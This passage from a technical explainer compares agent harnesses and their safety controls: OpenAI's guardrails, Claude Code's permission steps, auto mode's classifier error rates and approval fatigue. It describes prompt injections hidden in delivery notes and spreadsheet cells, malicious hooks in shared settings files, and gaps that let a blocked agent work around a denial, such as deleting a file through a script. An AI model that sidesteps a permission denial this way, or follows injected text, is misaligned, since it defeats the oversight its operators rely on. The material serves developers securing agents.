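The 20-point gain for GPT-5.3 Codex supports OpenAI's complaint about generic harnesses and suggests that an outside company can fix the problem. The test may have been very small, though. Trivedy and Daugherty don't give the number of tasks, but all three tau2-bench percentages could come from as few as 30 tasks if each ran once. With 30 tasks, the gain for Claude Opus 4.7 would be three tasks, which could easily be luck. LangChain also chose the tasks itself, and it didn't run the same models in OpenAI's or Anthropic's own harness, which would have settled the dispute.

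Trivedy and Daugherty point out that Claude Code ranked last among the harnesses submitted to Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.6. Teams can tune a harness for a public leaderboard, so this doesn't prove that Claude Code is worse in daily use. But it is consistent with a more careful test by Liu and Han, in which Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a minimal loop. On current evidence, a provider's harness has no reliable advantage on programming tasks. An independent framework does have to keep up with new models, though. LangChain took its profiles from guides that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, and it needs to revise them when a new model behaves differently.

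The two companies had argued about frameworks a year earlier, on different grounds. In a guide, OpenAI had called graphs like LangGraph's cumbersome for complex, changing workflows. Chase replied that OpenAI was confusing whether the developer writes a graph with whether the model chooses the steps, and that a node in a graph can be an agent that chooses its own steps. He was right about that, but he also claimed, without giving a basis for the figure, that OpenAI's SDK could do only 10% of what LangGraph can.

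Chase's more important argument is about ownership. *Your harness, your memory* (Chase, 2026) ranks three ways of depending on a provider. The mildest is to let the provider store conversations, as the Responses API does. A closed harness such as the Claude Agent SDK is worse, because another harness may not be able to use its records. A managed service that holds both the harness and the agent's long-term memory is the worst. A post on Mozilla.ai's blog, *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, similarly advises developers to treat provider-held state as a temporary speed-up and keep the real record themselves. It also accepts that such state can greatly improve results on long tasks, so developers who avoid it to stay independent may get worse results.

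LangChain sells hosting and monitoring for agents, so it has a commercial interest in warning people about its competitors. Chase illustrates the value of memory with an email assistant that had learned his preferences over several months. Someone deleted it by accident, and he had to teach a new one from scratch. The assistant ran on LangChain's own platform, and a backup would have helped him more than an open harness.

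## OpenAI's Agents SDK and its guardrails

OpenAI's Agents SDK does much the same job as LangChain's frameworks, but it comes from a company that also trains the models. OpenAI released it in March 2025 to replace Swarm, an earlier research project (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Agents SDK*). The developer's server hosts the program, stores the data and handles approval decisions, while the SDK runs the agent loop and calls the tools.

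### One refund from start to finish

An agent in the SDK is an object that combines a model with instructions and tools. Suppose the shop defines a triage agent, which reads every incoming message, and a refund agent, which can look up orders and pay refunds. The SDK's runner executes the loop, which OpenAI's *Running agents* describes step by step. When a customer reports that a $64 kettle arrived broken, the run goes as follows.

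1. The shop's program gives the message and the triage agent to the runner, which starts a trace and calls the model.
2. The model asks for a handoff to the refund agent. The runner switches to that agent's instructions and tools and calls the model again.
3. The model requests an order lookup. The runner calls the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model a third time.
4. The model requests a $64 refund. The runner performs any checks on the refund function, calls it, and sends the result back to the model.
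5. The model writes to the customer. The reply contains no tool call, so the runner treats it as the final output, checks it and returns it.

The developer can set a maximum number of turns, after which the runner raises an exception. A handler can replace the exception with a fixed reply, such as a notice that an employee will take over.

The runner accepts any text of the expected type as the final output if it comes with no tool calls, so a plain-text reply cut off mid-sentence by the length limit would seem to count as finished, as in the hand-written loop. If the developer requires structured output, broken JSON raises an exception instead.

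Developers can also edit the text the model reads by supplying a function called `call_model_input_filter`. Before each model call, the runner passes it the complete input and uses the version it returns. OpenAI's example keeps the instructions and the last five items. In a long conversation this would drop the record of an earlier refund, so the shop would need a filter that keeps it.

### What each guardrail covers

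A guardrail in the SDK is a function the developer writes, which can contain ordinary code or call another model. In OpenAI's standard example, a cheap model checks whether someone is using a customer-support agent to do math homework. If the guardrail trips, the runner raises an exception and stops the run.

| Guardrail | When it runs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Alongside the first agent, or before it | The user's message, for the first agent only |
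| Output | After the last agent finishes | The final output, for the agent that produced it |
| Tool | Before and after a function call | The function the developer attached it to, whichever agent calls it |

A tool guardrail can also intervene without stopping the run, by skipping the call or replacing its result and sending the model a message.

Under these rules, an input guardrail on the two-agent shop's refund agent never runs, because the triage agent always comes first. An output guardrail on the triage agent doesn't run when the refund agent writes the reply. The developer gets no error in either case. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns about this and recommends putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

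An input guardrail also can't detect a prompt injection in the delivery notes, since it checks only the customer's message. A guardrail on the lookup function can check the notes after the lookup and replace them before they are passed to the model.

Output guardrails run too late to prevent a payment. They can stop a reply that promises a $500 refund, but by then any refund the agent made has already gone out. If the shop's website shows the reply as the model writes it, the customer may already have read the promise.

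Tool guardrails do not apply to many tools. The Python edition of *Guardrails* excludes hosted tools, such as web search, file search, code execution and hosted MCP connections, and the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands or edit files. Handoffs are also excluded. According to the Japanese edition, *ガードレール*, a handoff appears to the model as something like a function, but the SDK processes it separately. Developers cannot set tool guardrails directly on an agent that another agent calls as a tool, though any functions that agent uses keep their own guardrails.

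Whether the shop can attach a tool guardrail therefore depends on how it connects to the courier's tracking server. If OpenAI's servers make the connection, the shop can't attach one, though it can require approval for each lookup. If the shop's own program connects to the same server, the shop can attach one, according to Arcjet, a security company that reviewed OpenAI's documentation in September 2026 for a comparison with its own product.

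### When a check trips after the payment

Input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default, which saves time when the message is harmless. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time a guardrail flags the message.

Suppose the shop's check normally takes 0.5 seconds but takes 3 seconds on a busy afternoon. Each of the agent's model calls takes 0.8 seconds, and each function takes 0.1 seconds.

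| Seconds after the message | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | The check and the triage agent start |
| 0.8 | The triage agent hands over to the refund agent |
| 1.6 | The refund agent requests the order lookup |
| 1.7 | The lookup finishes |
| 2.5 | The refund agent requests the refund |
| 2.6 | The payment system sends $64 |
| 3.0 | The check trips and the runner stops the agent |

The shop's program catches the exception and tells the customer it can't help with the request, although the money has gone. In testing, the check took half a second and would have stopped the run before the first handoff.

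The developer can prevent this by setting `run_in_parallel` to false, which makes the agent wait for the check. Every customer then waits an extra half second, or three seconds when the check is slow. The delay is worthwhile for an agent that can pay refunds. For an agent that only answers questions about opening hours, parallel checking is fine because a guardrail that trips late wastes only a few tokens.

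### A model's judgment and a $100 rule

The shop could enforce its limit with a tool guardrail on the refund function.

```python
@tool_input_guardrail
def refund_limit(data):
    args = json.loads(data.context.tool_arguments or "{}")
    earlier = refunds_on(args["order_id"])   # from the shop's records
    if args["amount"] <= 0 or earlier + args["amount"] > 100:
        return ToolGuardrailFunctionOutput.reject_content(
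            "Over the limit. Use large_refund instead.")
    return ToolGuardrailFunctionOutput.allow()
```

This rule stops a $640 refund whether the model misplaced a digit, misread the order or followed an instruction hidden in the delivery notes. But it allows a $90 refund to someone whose kettle works. It also can't stop the agent from promising $500 in its reply, because it checks only tool calls.

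A guardrail that uses a model to check the conversation might detect that the customer first described the kettle as broken and later as missing, or that the reply offers more than the shop allows. But it might miss both problems, and a hostile message that misleads the agent's model may mislead the checking model too. The shop should use code for any check it can express as a number or a database lookup, and the model for checks that require reading the text.

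The code's check can also fail if the model requests two $70 refunds on one order in the same reply. If the program runs them at the same time, both checks may find no earlier refunds and let the payments through. The payment system can prevent this by checking the total and recording the refund in one step. Arcjet also recommends putting authorization in the services that the tools call, because neither its product nor OpenAI's guardrails cover hosted tools or handoffs.

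Guardrails need testing like any other code. The homework example in the JavaScript guide has its condition reversed, so it trips when the message is *not* about homework. A shop that copied it would block ordinary customer questions and let homework requests through. OpenAI's newer guide has the correct condition.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests to the shop are fraudulent, and a model-based check catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The check flags 90 fraudulent requests and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged requests are fraudulent. The other 10 fraudulent requests get through.

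In general, if a fraction $r$ of requests is harmful, and the check flags a fraction $s$ of harmful requests and a fraction $f$ of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}.$$

Catching more fraud barely changes the share of alarms that are real. A check that caught all 100 fraudulent requests would raise 1,099 alarms, 9% of them real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise the share to 47%, because honest requests outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1.

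The check can be useful even though only 8% of its alarms are real. If an employee takes two minutes to review each alarm, all 1,089 take about 36 hours. If each fraudulent request would otherwise have cost the shop $100, the check saves the shop $9,000, probably far more than it pays for those hours. But if the shop lets the guardrail end the conversation without review, it turns away 999 honest customers to stop 90 dishonest ones. Employees who see eleven false alarms for each real one may also start dismissing alarms without reading them.

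False alarms add up when a check runs at every step. If a model judges each tool call and wrongly flags 1% of them, a courier dispute with 50 tool calls has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The $100 rule doesn't have this problem because it always returns the same result for the same amount and refund history.

OpenAI's guides don't give error rates for their example checks, and the shop couldn't learn much about refund fraud from an error rate for homework. The shop has to measure its own check on old messages. If the check raises no false alarms on 300 honest messages, the true rate could still be about 1%, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of messages. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest messages with no false alarms. Fraudulent examples are harder to collect, because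 only 100 in every 100,000 requests to the shop are fraudulent.

### Handing over or keeping the conversation

After a handoff, the new agent answers the customer. A developer can instead let the first agent call another as a tool, get a result back, and write the reply itself. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends choosing between the two based on which agent should be responsible for the final answer.

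Suppose the customer with the broken kettle also asks about the warranty on a toaster. With a handoff, the refund agent deals with the kettle but may have no information about warranties. If the triage agent calls the refund agent as a tool instead, it can also call a warranty agent and combine both answers. But handling the refund this way takes an extra model call, and the triage agent can introduce mistakes when it passes on results, such as telling the customer the money will arrive today when the refund agent reported five days.

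The choice also determines where the output guardrail belongs. It has to be on the refund agent with a handoff, and on the triage agent with the other design. The $100 rule works in both designs because the developer attached it to the refund function.

By default, the new agent in a handoff receives the whole conversation, including any hostile text the customer wrote. The developer can filter what the new agent receives, and an experimental option turns the earlier conversation into a single message. OpenAI advises against splitting an agent unless the next part of the work needs different instructions, tools or policies.

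### Saving a paused run

The `refund_limit` guardrail directs larger refunds to a second function, `large_refund`, which the developer marks with `needs_approval=True`. When a customer asks for $140 back on a coffee machine and the model calls `large_refund`, the runner returns a list of pending calls and a state object from which the run can continue, instead of executing the call. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK uses permission rules and hooks for approvals like this.

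The shop's program converts the state to text and saves it in a database. When an employee decides, perhaps the next day, the program loads the state, marks the call as approved or rejected, and gives the state back to the runner. If the employee rejects the call, the model receives a message whose wording the developer can change. The process also works when the call comes from an agent that took over through a handoff or from one used as a tool.

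The SDK pauses before the function starts, so resuming can't repeat a payment the way it did in the LangGraph example. The developer's function could still fail halfway through.

OpenAI's sample code approves every pending call in a loop without asking anyone, which is enough to demonstrate the mechanism. If the shop copied this code into its product, every large refund would go through.

For agents that do authorized cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it, and refusing the action if the review times out. This is good advice for refunds too, because an employee can judge a refund better from the order record and the amount than from the agent's argument for paying it. Codex has an automatic reviewer for sensitive actions, but programs built with the Agents SDK don't inherit it.

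### What the traces record

The SDK records a trace of every run without any extra code. According to OpenObserve, a monitoring company, each trace contains nested entries for the agents, model calls, tools, guardrails and handoffs. In the busy afternoon example, the trace should show both the refund and the check that tripped after it.

By default, the SDK sends OpenAI traces that include the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls. Here, that would mean the customer's message and the result of the order lookup, which might contain an address. Developers can leave out this content by setting `trace_include_sensitive_data` to `False`, turn off tracing altogether, or replace the default destination with their own. If they only add a second destination, the SDK still sends traces to OpenAI.

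It is best to decide this before the first customer uses the product. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Urgent Need for Ability to DELETE Agent SDK Traces from Org Data*, a user complained of finding no way to delete traces that had captured sensitive data by mistake. The post may be out of date, so a developer should check whether OpenAI has since added a way to delete them.

Removing the content also makes a trace less useful. The trace would still show that the agent called the refund function, but not the refund amount. The SDK also sends traces in batches, so a crash might lose the most recent entries. The shop should keep its own log of proposed and completed refunds, as it did with the hand-written loop.

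### The April 2026 update

OpenAI added sandboxes to the SDK in April 2026 and separated them from the harness. The harness holds the credentials, calls the model and keeps the state of the run, while the sandbox contains the agent's files and runs the code the agent writes. Developers can supply their own sandbox or use one of seven supported services, including Cloudflare, Modal and Vercel. A manifest specifies the files and storage that the agent should find in the sandbox.

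This suits an agent that analyzes a supplier's spreadsheet. A cell might contain a hidden instruction to print every password the program can find. If the model follows it, the code won't find the key to the payment system, because the key isn't in the container where the code runs. But if the same agent can call the refund function, the hidden instruction might lead it to request a refund, and the harness would use the key to issue it, so the $100 rule is still necessary.

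The separation also helps agents recover from crashes. OpenAI says the SDK can save a snapshot of the agent's state and restore it in a new container if the old one fails or expires. An agent that had been working on a disputed courier claim for an hour could continue from the last checkpoint. Agents can also use several sandboxes at once, for instance one for each sub-agent.

With the update, agents work more through shell commands and file edits. According to the Python guide, tool guardrails don't cover the tools for either, so the developer has to limit the agent by controlling which files the sandbox contains and whether it can reach the network. In OpenAI's example, an agent gets a folder of financial figures and is told to use only the files in it. The model might not follow that instruction, so a developer who wants to be sure the agent doesn't read payroll data has to keep that data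 out of the sandbox.

Techzine's *OpenAI's new Agents SDK focuses on safety and scalability* summarized OpenAI's pitch for the update as a middle ground between open frameworks and closed systems. That fairly describes who makes the decisions. In the Agents API, OpenAI runs the orchestration, compaction and recovery, whereas an SDK developer can change the model's input before each call and choose where the sandbox runs. But LangGraph, like the SDK, runs in the developer's own program, and the SDK works with other companies' models, so the SDK is not clearly separate from an open framework.

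OpenAI's claim that its harness makes agents more reliable still rests on customers' statements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* quotes the chief AI officer of LexisNexis, who says the SDK lets teams build legal agents without first building the infrastructure. That could save development time even if the agents perform no better than they would in LangGraph.

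## The Claude Agent SDK and its permission system

The Claude Agent SDK includes a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so developers get its harness, with tools that read, write and edit files, run shell commands and search the web. With OpenAI's Agents SDK, developers choose each agent's tools themselves.

Developers also get Anthropic's defaults. Claude Code picks the effort level if the developer doesn't set one, and sets no limit on turns or spending unless the developer adds one. A spending limit is approximate, because Claude Code can't calculate the cost of a reply until the reply arrives. A run with a $5 limit can exceed it by the cost of one reply, plus whatever its sub-agents spend before they stop.

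Compaction can drop a $100 refund limit that the shop stated in the first message. Anthropic therefore recommends putting lasting rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code adds to every request.

The refund agent needs none of the built-in tools, and giving it a shell would only expose the shop's server to prompt injection. The tools are more useful for disputed courier claims, where the agent has to read months of letters and compare spreadsheets.

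### One shell command, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the claims agent to tidy its working folder, and the model proposes `rm claims-2025.csv`, which would delete last year's claims. Claude Code checks the command in six steps, in an order Anthropic documents.

1. **Hooks.** The shop's hook receives the tool's name and the full command. It can deny the command, rewrite it, approve it or leave the decision to later steps. If several hooks disagree, the strictest answer wins. A hook's approval doesn't override the deny and ask rules.
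2. **Deny rules.** These come from the developer's code or a settings file. The rule `Bash(rm *)`, where Bash is the tool that runs shell commands, would stop this command in every permission mode.
3. **Ask rules.** A matching rule sends the command to the shop's application for approval, even if an allow rule also matches.
4. **Permission mode.** This general setting can approve or deny the command, or pass it on.
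5. **Allow rules.** A matching rule approves the command. Read-only commands, such as one that lists the folder, run without a rule.
6. **The callback.** `canUseTool` is a function in the shop's application that could show the command to an employee and return the answer.

The table shows what each mode does with this command if no hook or rule applies.

| Mode | Result for `rm claims-2025.csv` |
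|---|---|
| `default` | It goes to the callback, and Claude Code denies it if there is none |
| `acceptEdits` | It runs, because the file is in the working folder |
| `plan` | A classifier reviews it, if auto mode is available |
| `auto` | A classifier reviews it |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code denies it |
| `bypassPermissions` | It runs |

A developer who chooses `acceptEdits` so that the agent can correct spreadsheets also allows the agent to delete them, which the setting's name doesn't suggest.

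If Claude Code denies the command, the model gets the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach. It might write a Python script that deletes the file, and `Bash(rm *)` wouldn't match the command that runs the script.

The order of the steps has also changed. An earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation put allow rules before ask rules. Suppose the shop allows all shell commands but has an ask rule for `rm`. The agent would have deleted the file without asking under the old order, but now the employee sees the command first. The shop should therefore retest its rules whenever it updates the SDK.

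### Approving a tool doesn't restrict the others

Despite its name, the option `allowed_tools` approves the listed tools in advance but doesn't limit the agent to them. If the shop lists only `Read`, the model can still call the tools that write files and run commands, and in `bypassPermissions` mode the SDK allows those calls. To remove a built-in tool, the developer has to name it in `disallowed_tools`, which hides it from the model.

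For an agent that runs unattended, Anthropic suggests combining `allowed_tools` with the `dontAsk` mode. Claude Code then denies every call that would otherwise need approval, but the agent can still read files in its working folder and run read-only commands.

Approving a tool in advance can also disable a check. Suppose the shop adds its refund function as a tool and enforces the $100 limit in `canUseTool`. Employees complain about the number of approval requests, so a developer adds the function to `allowed_tools`. The allow rule now approves every refund before the callback can run, so nothing enforces the limit. The TypeScript SDK prints a warning but doesn't prevent this. Enforcing the limit in a hook would have worked, because hooks run before allow rules.

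Anthropic describes a weakness in hooks as well. If the shop's hook looks up earlier refunds and the database is down, the hook raises an error, and by default Claude Code continues with the remaining steps. If the refund function is in `allowed_tools`, the refund goes through. If the database is slow and the hook times out, Claude Code blocks the call. Recent versions have an option that also blocks the call after an error. The shop should turn it on for any hook that protects money, or put the check inside the refund function.

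File rules have gaps too. The rule `Edit(//secrets/**)` stops Claude Code's file tools and ordinary shell redirection from writing to the `/secrets` folder, but a script that the agent runs can still write there. If the developer writes the rule with `Write` instead of `Edit`, it has no effect. To block scripts as well, the shop needs a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

### How settings files change an agent's behavior

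By default, the SDK reads the same user and project settings files as Claude Code. These files can contain permission rules, hooks and instructions. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code features in the SDK* lists where each one comes from. Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md from the working folder and every folder above it.

The same code can therefore behave differently on two machines. If a developer's personal settings allow all Python commands, the claims agent may be able to run its scripts on their laptop but not on the server. A forgotten settings file on the server is more dangerous, because it could allow commands that Claude Code denied in the developer's tests.

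The effect of conflicting instructions is harder to predict than that of conflicting permissions. If one CLAUDE.md file sets a refund limit of $100 and an old one in a parent folder sets it at $150, the model receives both, and the result depends on how it interprets them.

Developers can stop these files from loading by passing an empty list as `settingSources`. This also turns off CLAUDE.md, so lasting rules belong in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer sets in code. Some inputs still load, including settings managed by the organization and the agent's automatic memory. If a company runs the claims agent for several shops, that memory could carry notes about one shop into another's session. Anthropic tells such companies to give each customer a separate file system and switch off the memory.

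Anthropic has changed this default twice. Version 0.1.0 stopped loading settings files so that deployed applications would have "predictable behavior", according to the migration guide at the time. Anthropic soon reversed the change, according to the current guide. In the same guide, Anthropic warns that Python versions up to 0.1.59 treated an empty list as an omitted option, so they loaded every settings file when the developer had asked for none.

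Settings files can also carry an attack. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder, but it used to read the project's settings before asking, so a hook that an attacker had placed in a shared repository could run without consent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings.

### How carefully do people review commands?

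If a command reaches the callback, the decision may depend on an employee who has already seen fifty others that day. People pay less attention when they receive many such requests, a problem called approval fatigue, which Anthropic noticed within weeks of launching Claude Code. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) it put the share at 97%.

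A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will also approve 97. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to plans than to commands. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, and few people have preferences about routine steps such as how an agent lists a folder.

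Anthropic's August post also reports a direct test of attention to permission prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to review commands, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

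The testers weren't working on their own projects, so 13.6% may underestimate how careful developers are with their own files. The decline over a session is more worrying because the same setup produced both figures, though testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

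Approval fatigue also makes records misleading. If an employee approves `rm claims-2025.csv` without reading it, the shop's log still shows a human approval, and anyone investigating the loss may assume the employee considered the risk. Asking for approval of every command can provide less oversight than asking only for refunds over $100, because employees can give the rarer requests some thought.

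Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used `bypassPermissions` or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

### Auto mode and its errors

Auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier model that allows or blocks actions. File reads and edits inside the project don't need its review. For most other actions, including shell commands, a fast filter first gives a one-word answer. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews it again with step-by-step reasoning. According to Anthropic's engineering account, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

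The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving an action, and the tool results, so that hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly. This also withholds useful evidence. If the claims agent has compared two spreadsheets and found that `claims-2025.csv` is a duplicate, the classifier can't see that result.

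In the engineering account, a false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it allows.

| Test | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

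The second stage can only clear actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. In 10,000 harmless calls, it cuts wrongly blocked calls from 850 to 40. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent sees the refusal and tries another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

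The 17% comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It might likewise treat the employee's request that the claims agent tidy up the folder as permission to delete last year's claims.

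Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every command, and it recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. But few people seem to review that carefully, judging by the testers' 13.6%. The 89% is less useful for predicting how auto mode handles ambiguous requests, because the commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous.

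Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the result is almost entirely due to the models' own resistance.

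In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. Applications built with a recent version of the SDK still start in `default` mode unless the developer or a settings file specifies another.

### Do experienced users supervise in a different way?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through Anthropic's API, and found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.

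Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents, from approving each step to watching for problems. It concludes that regulators shouldn't require human approval for every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of good supervision, though. Anthropic points out that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was explicitly to stop a dangerous action. The study also doesn't report how many harmful actions users missed, which is necessary for comparing approval with monitoring.

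Interruption can also come too late. Deleting `claims-2025.csv` takes a fraction of a second, so an employee who notices the command has probably already lost the file. This matters less for most work because Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls through its API are irreversible. Software developers can also test and undo most changes, but the shop can't recall a refund. In a later account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that supervision by interruption is fallible, because users have to be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes wrong.

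Nobody watches the refund agent's conversations as they happen, so the shop can't count on anyone interrupting the agent. The shop can use an ask rule for deletions and otherwise require approval only for larger refunds, so that employees have time to read each request.

### The quality problems of March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness.

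| Change | Dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, lower effort had led to slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users could raise the setting again, but most kept the new default.

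The bug came from an attempt to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but it kept deleting it on every later turn. An approval can easily take more than an hour, so if an employee had approved one of the claims agent's steps after lunch, the agent could have continued without its earlier reasoning about which parcels the courier had already paid for. The bug also made the provider's discount for recently processed text less effective, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

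The third change added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The three problems affected Claude Code, the Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but not the API. A team that had written its own loop on the Messages API would have had the same model without them. Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models "were not to blame".

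Anthropic doesn't say how much each change affected SDK users. A developer who had set the effort explicitly shouldn't have noticed the new default. The SDK had stopped using Claude Code's system prompt by default, so the word limits probably affected only applications that had opted into it. The bug was harder to avoid because developers had no reason to expect it.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Many employees were using different builds from the public, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most terminal sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

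Outsiders had found signs of the decline in their own records. Because Claude Code saves its sessions on the user's disk, Stella Laurenzo could analyze 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code right away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her report, but the symptoms match closely.

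Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the public version, test every system prompt change on each model, and introduce risky changes gradually. These measures should catch some problems earlier, but they can't cover every application. For example, Anthropic doesn't have the shop's courier claims to test on.

### How far does pinning a version help?

A developer can pin the SDK, which means staying on one version until they choose to change it. The package includes a copy of Claude Code, so pinning normally fixes the harness version too. A developer who had pinned a version from February would probably have avoided both the bug and the word limits, since Anthropic removed both through new releases. Pinning helps less if the pinned version is already faulty. A developer who pinned on March 30 would have kept the bug long after April 10.

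Staying on an old version also leaves its security problems unfixed. Before version 2.1.208 of Claude Code, if a user interrupted the agent while a hook was still checking a tool call, the call could go ahead. A team that never updates will never get the option that blocks a call when a hook fails.

An agent's behavior can change even when the version doesn't. The provider can retire the model, and a new model may need a newer harness. Settings files on the server can change, and Claude Code can also fetch an organization's settings from Anthropic's servers. Auto mode's scan for prompt injection runs on Anthropic's servers too, so Anthropic could update it without a new release.

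The shop can test each new version on old claims before installing it, and at least one test should leave a session idle for more than an hour. These tests would catch a serious fault but probably not a small decline. If an update lowered the claims agent's success rate from 80% to 77%, the shop would need about 2,900 claims for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same claims reduces the number needed, but few shops have even a thousand courier disputes with known answers.

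## Anthropic's research system and delegation to sub-agents

When a courier dispute involves more letters than fit in one context window, the claims agent can start sub-agents, give each some of the letters, and work from their reports. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature, which uses this design to answer questions by searching the web and a company's own documents.

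### How the research system divides a question

1. A lead agent reads the question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several sub-agents, typically three to five. Each gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
3. The sub-agents search at the same time, each in its own context window, and return their findings.
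4. The lead agent combines the findings and either starts more sub-agents or finishes the research.
5. A separate agent goes through the report and the documents and adds citations.

In early versions, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The lead agent also started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. Anthropic fixed this mainly by changing the prompt, which now recommends one agent for finding a fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research.

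Working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But the lead agent waited for each group of sub-agents to finish, so it couldn't redirect one that had misunderstood its task, and a single slow search could hold up the whole system.

### What the 90.2% gain means

On Anthropic's internal evaluation, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with sub-agents running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't publish the scores, so the improvement could be from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. It doesn't give the number of questions either. Its example task is to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which sub-agents can divide by company. An evaluation with many such questions would favor the multi-agent system.

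The evaluation may also have compared systems that used different numbers of tokens. Anthropic's agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent run costs nearly four times as much as a single-agent run. Anthropic doesn't say whether the single agent in the evaluation was allowed to use as many tokens as the multi-agent system. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

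Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they spend enough tokens on the problem. Spending tokens across several agents helps when a single agent has filled its context window and can't usefully read more, but it is a weak reason to pay for five agents when one could have kept searching.

### What a sub-agent receives and returns

The Claude Agent SDK provides a tool called `Agent` for delegation. The model calls it with a written task, and Claude Code starts a sub-agent with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic, the sub-agent normally receives that task, its own system prompt, basic details such as the working folder, and the CLAUDE.md files. It doesn't receive the conversation, the files the parent has read or the parent's system prompt. In OpenAI's SDK, an agent that takes over through a handoff gets the whole conversation by default.

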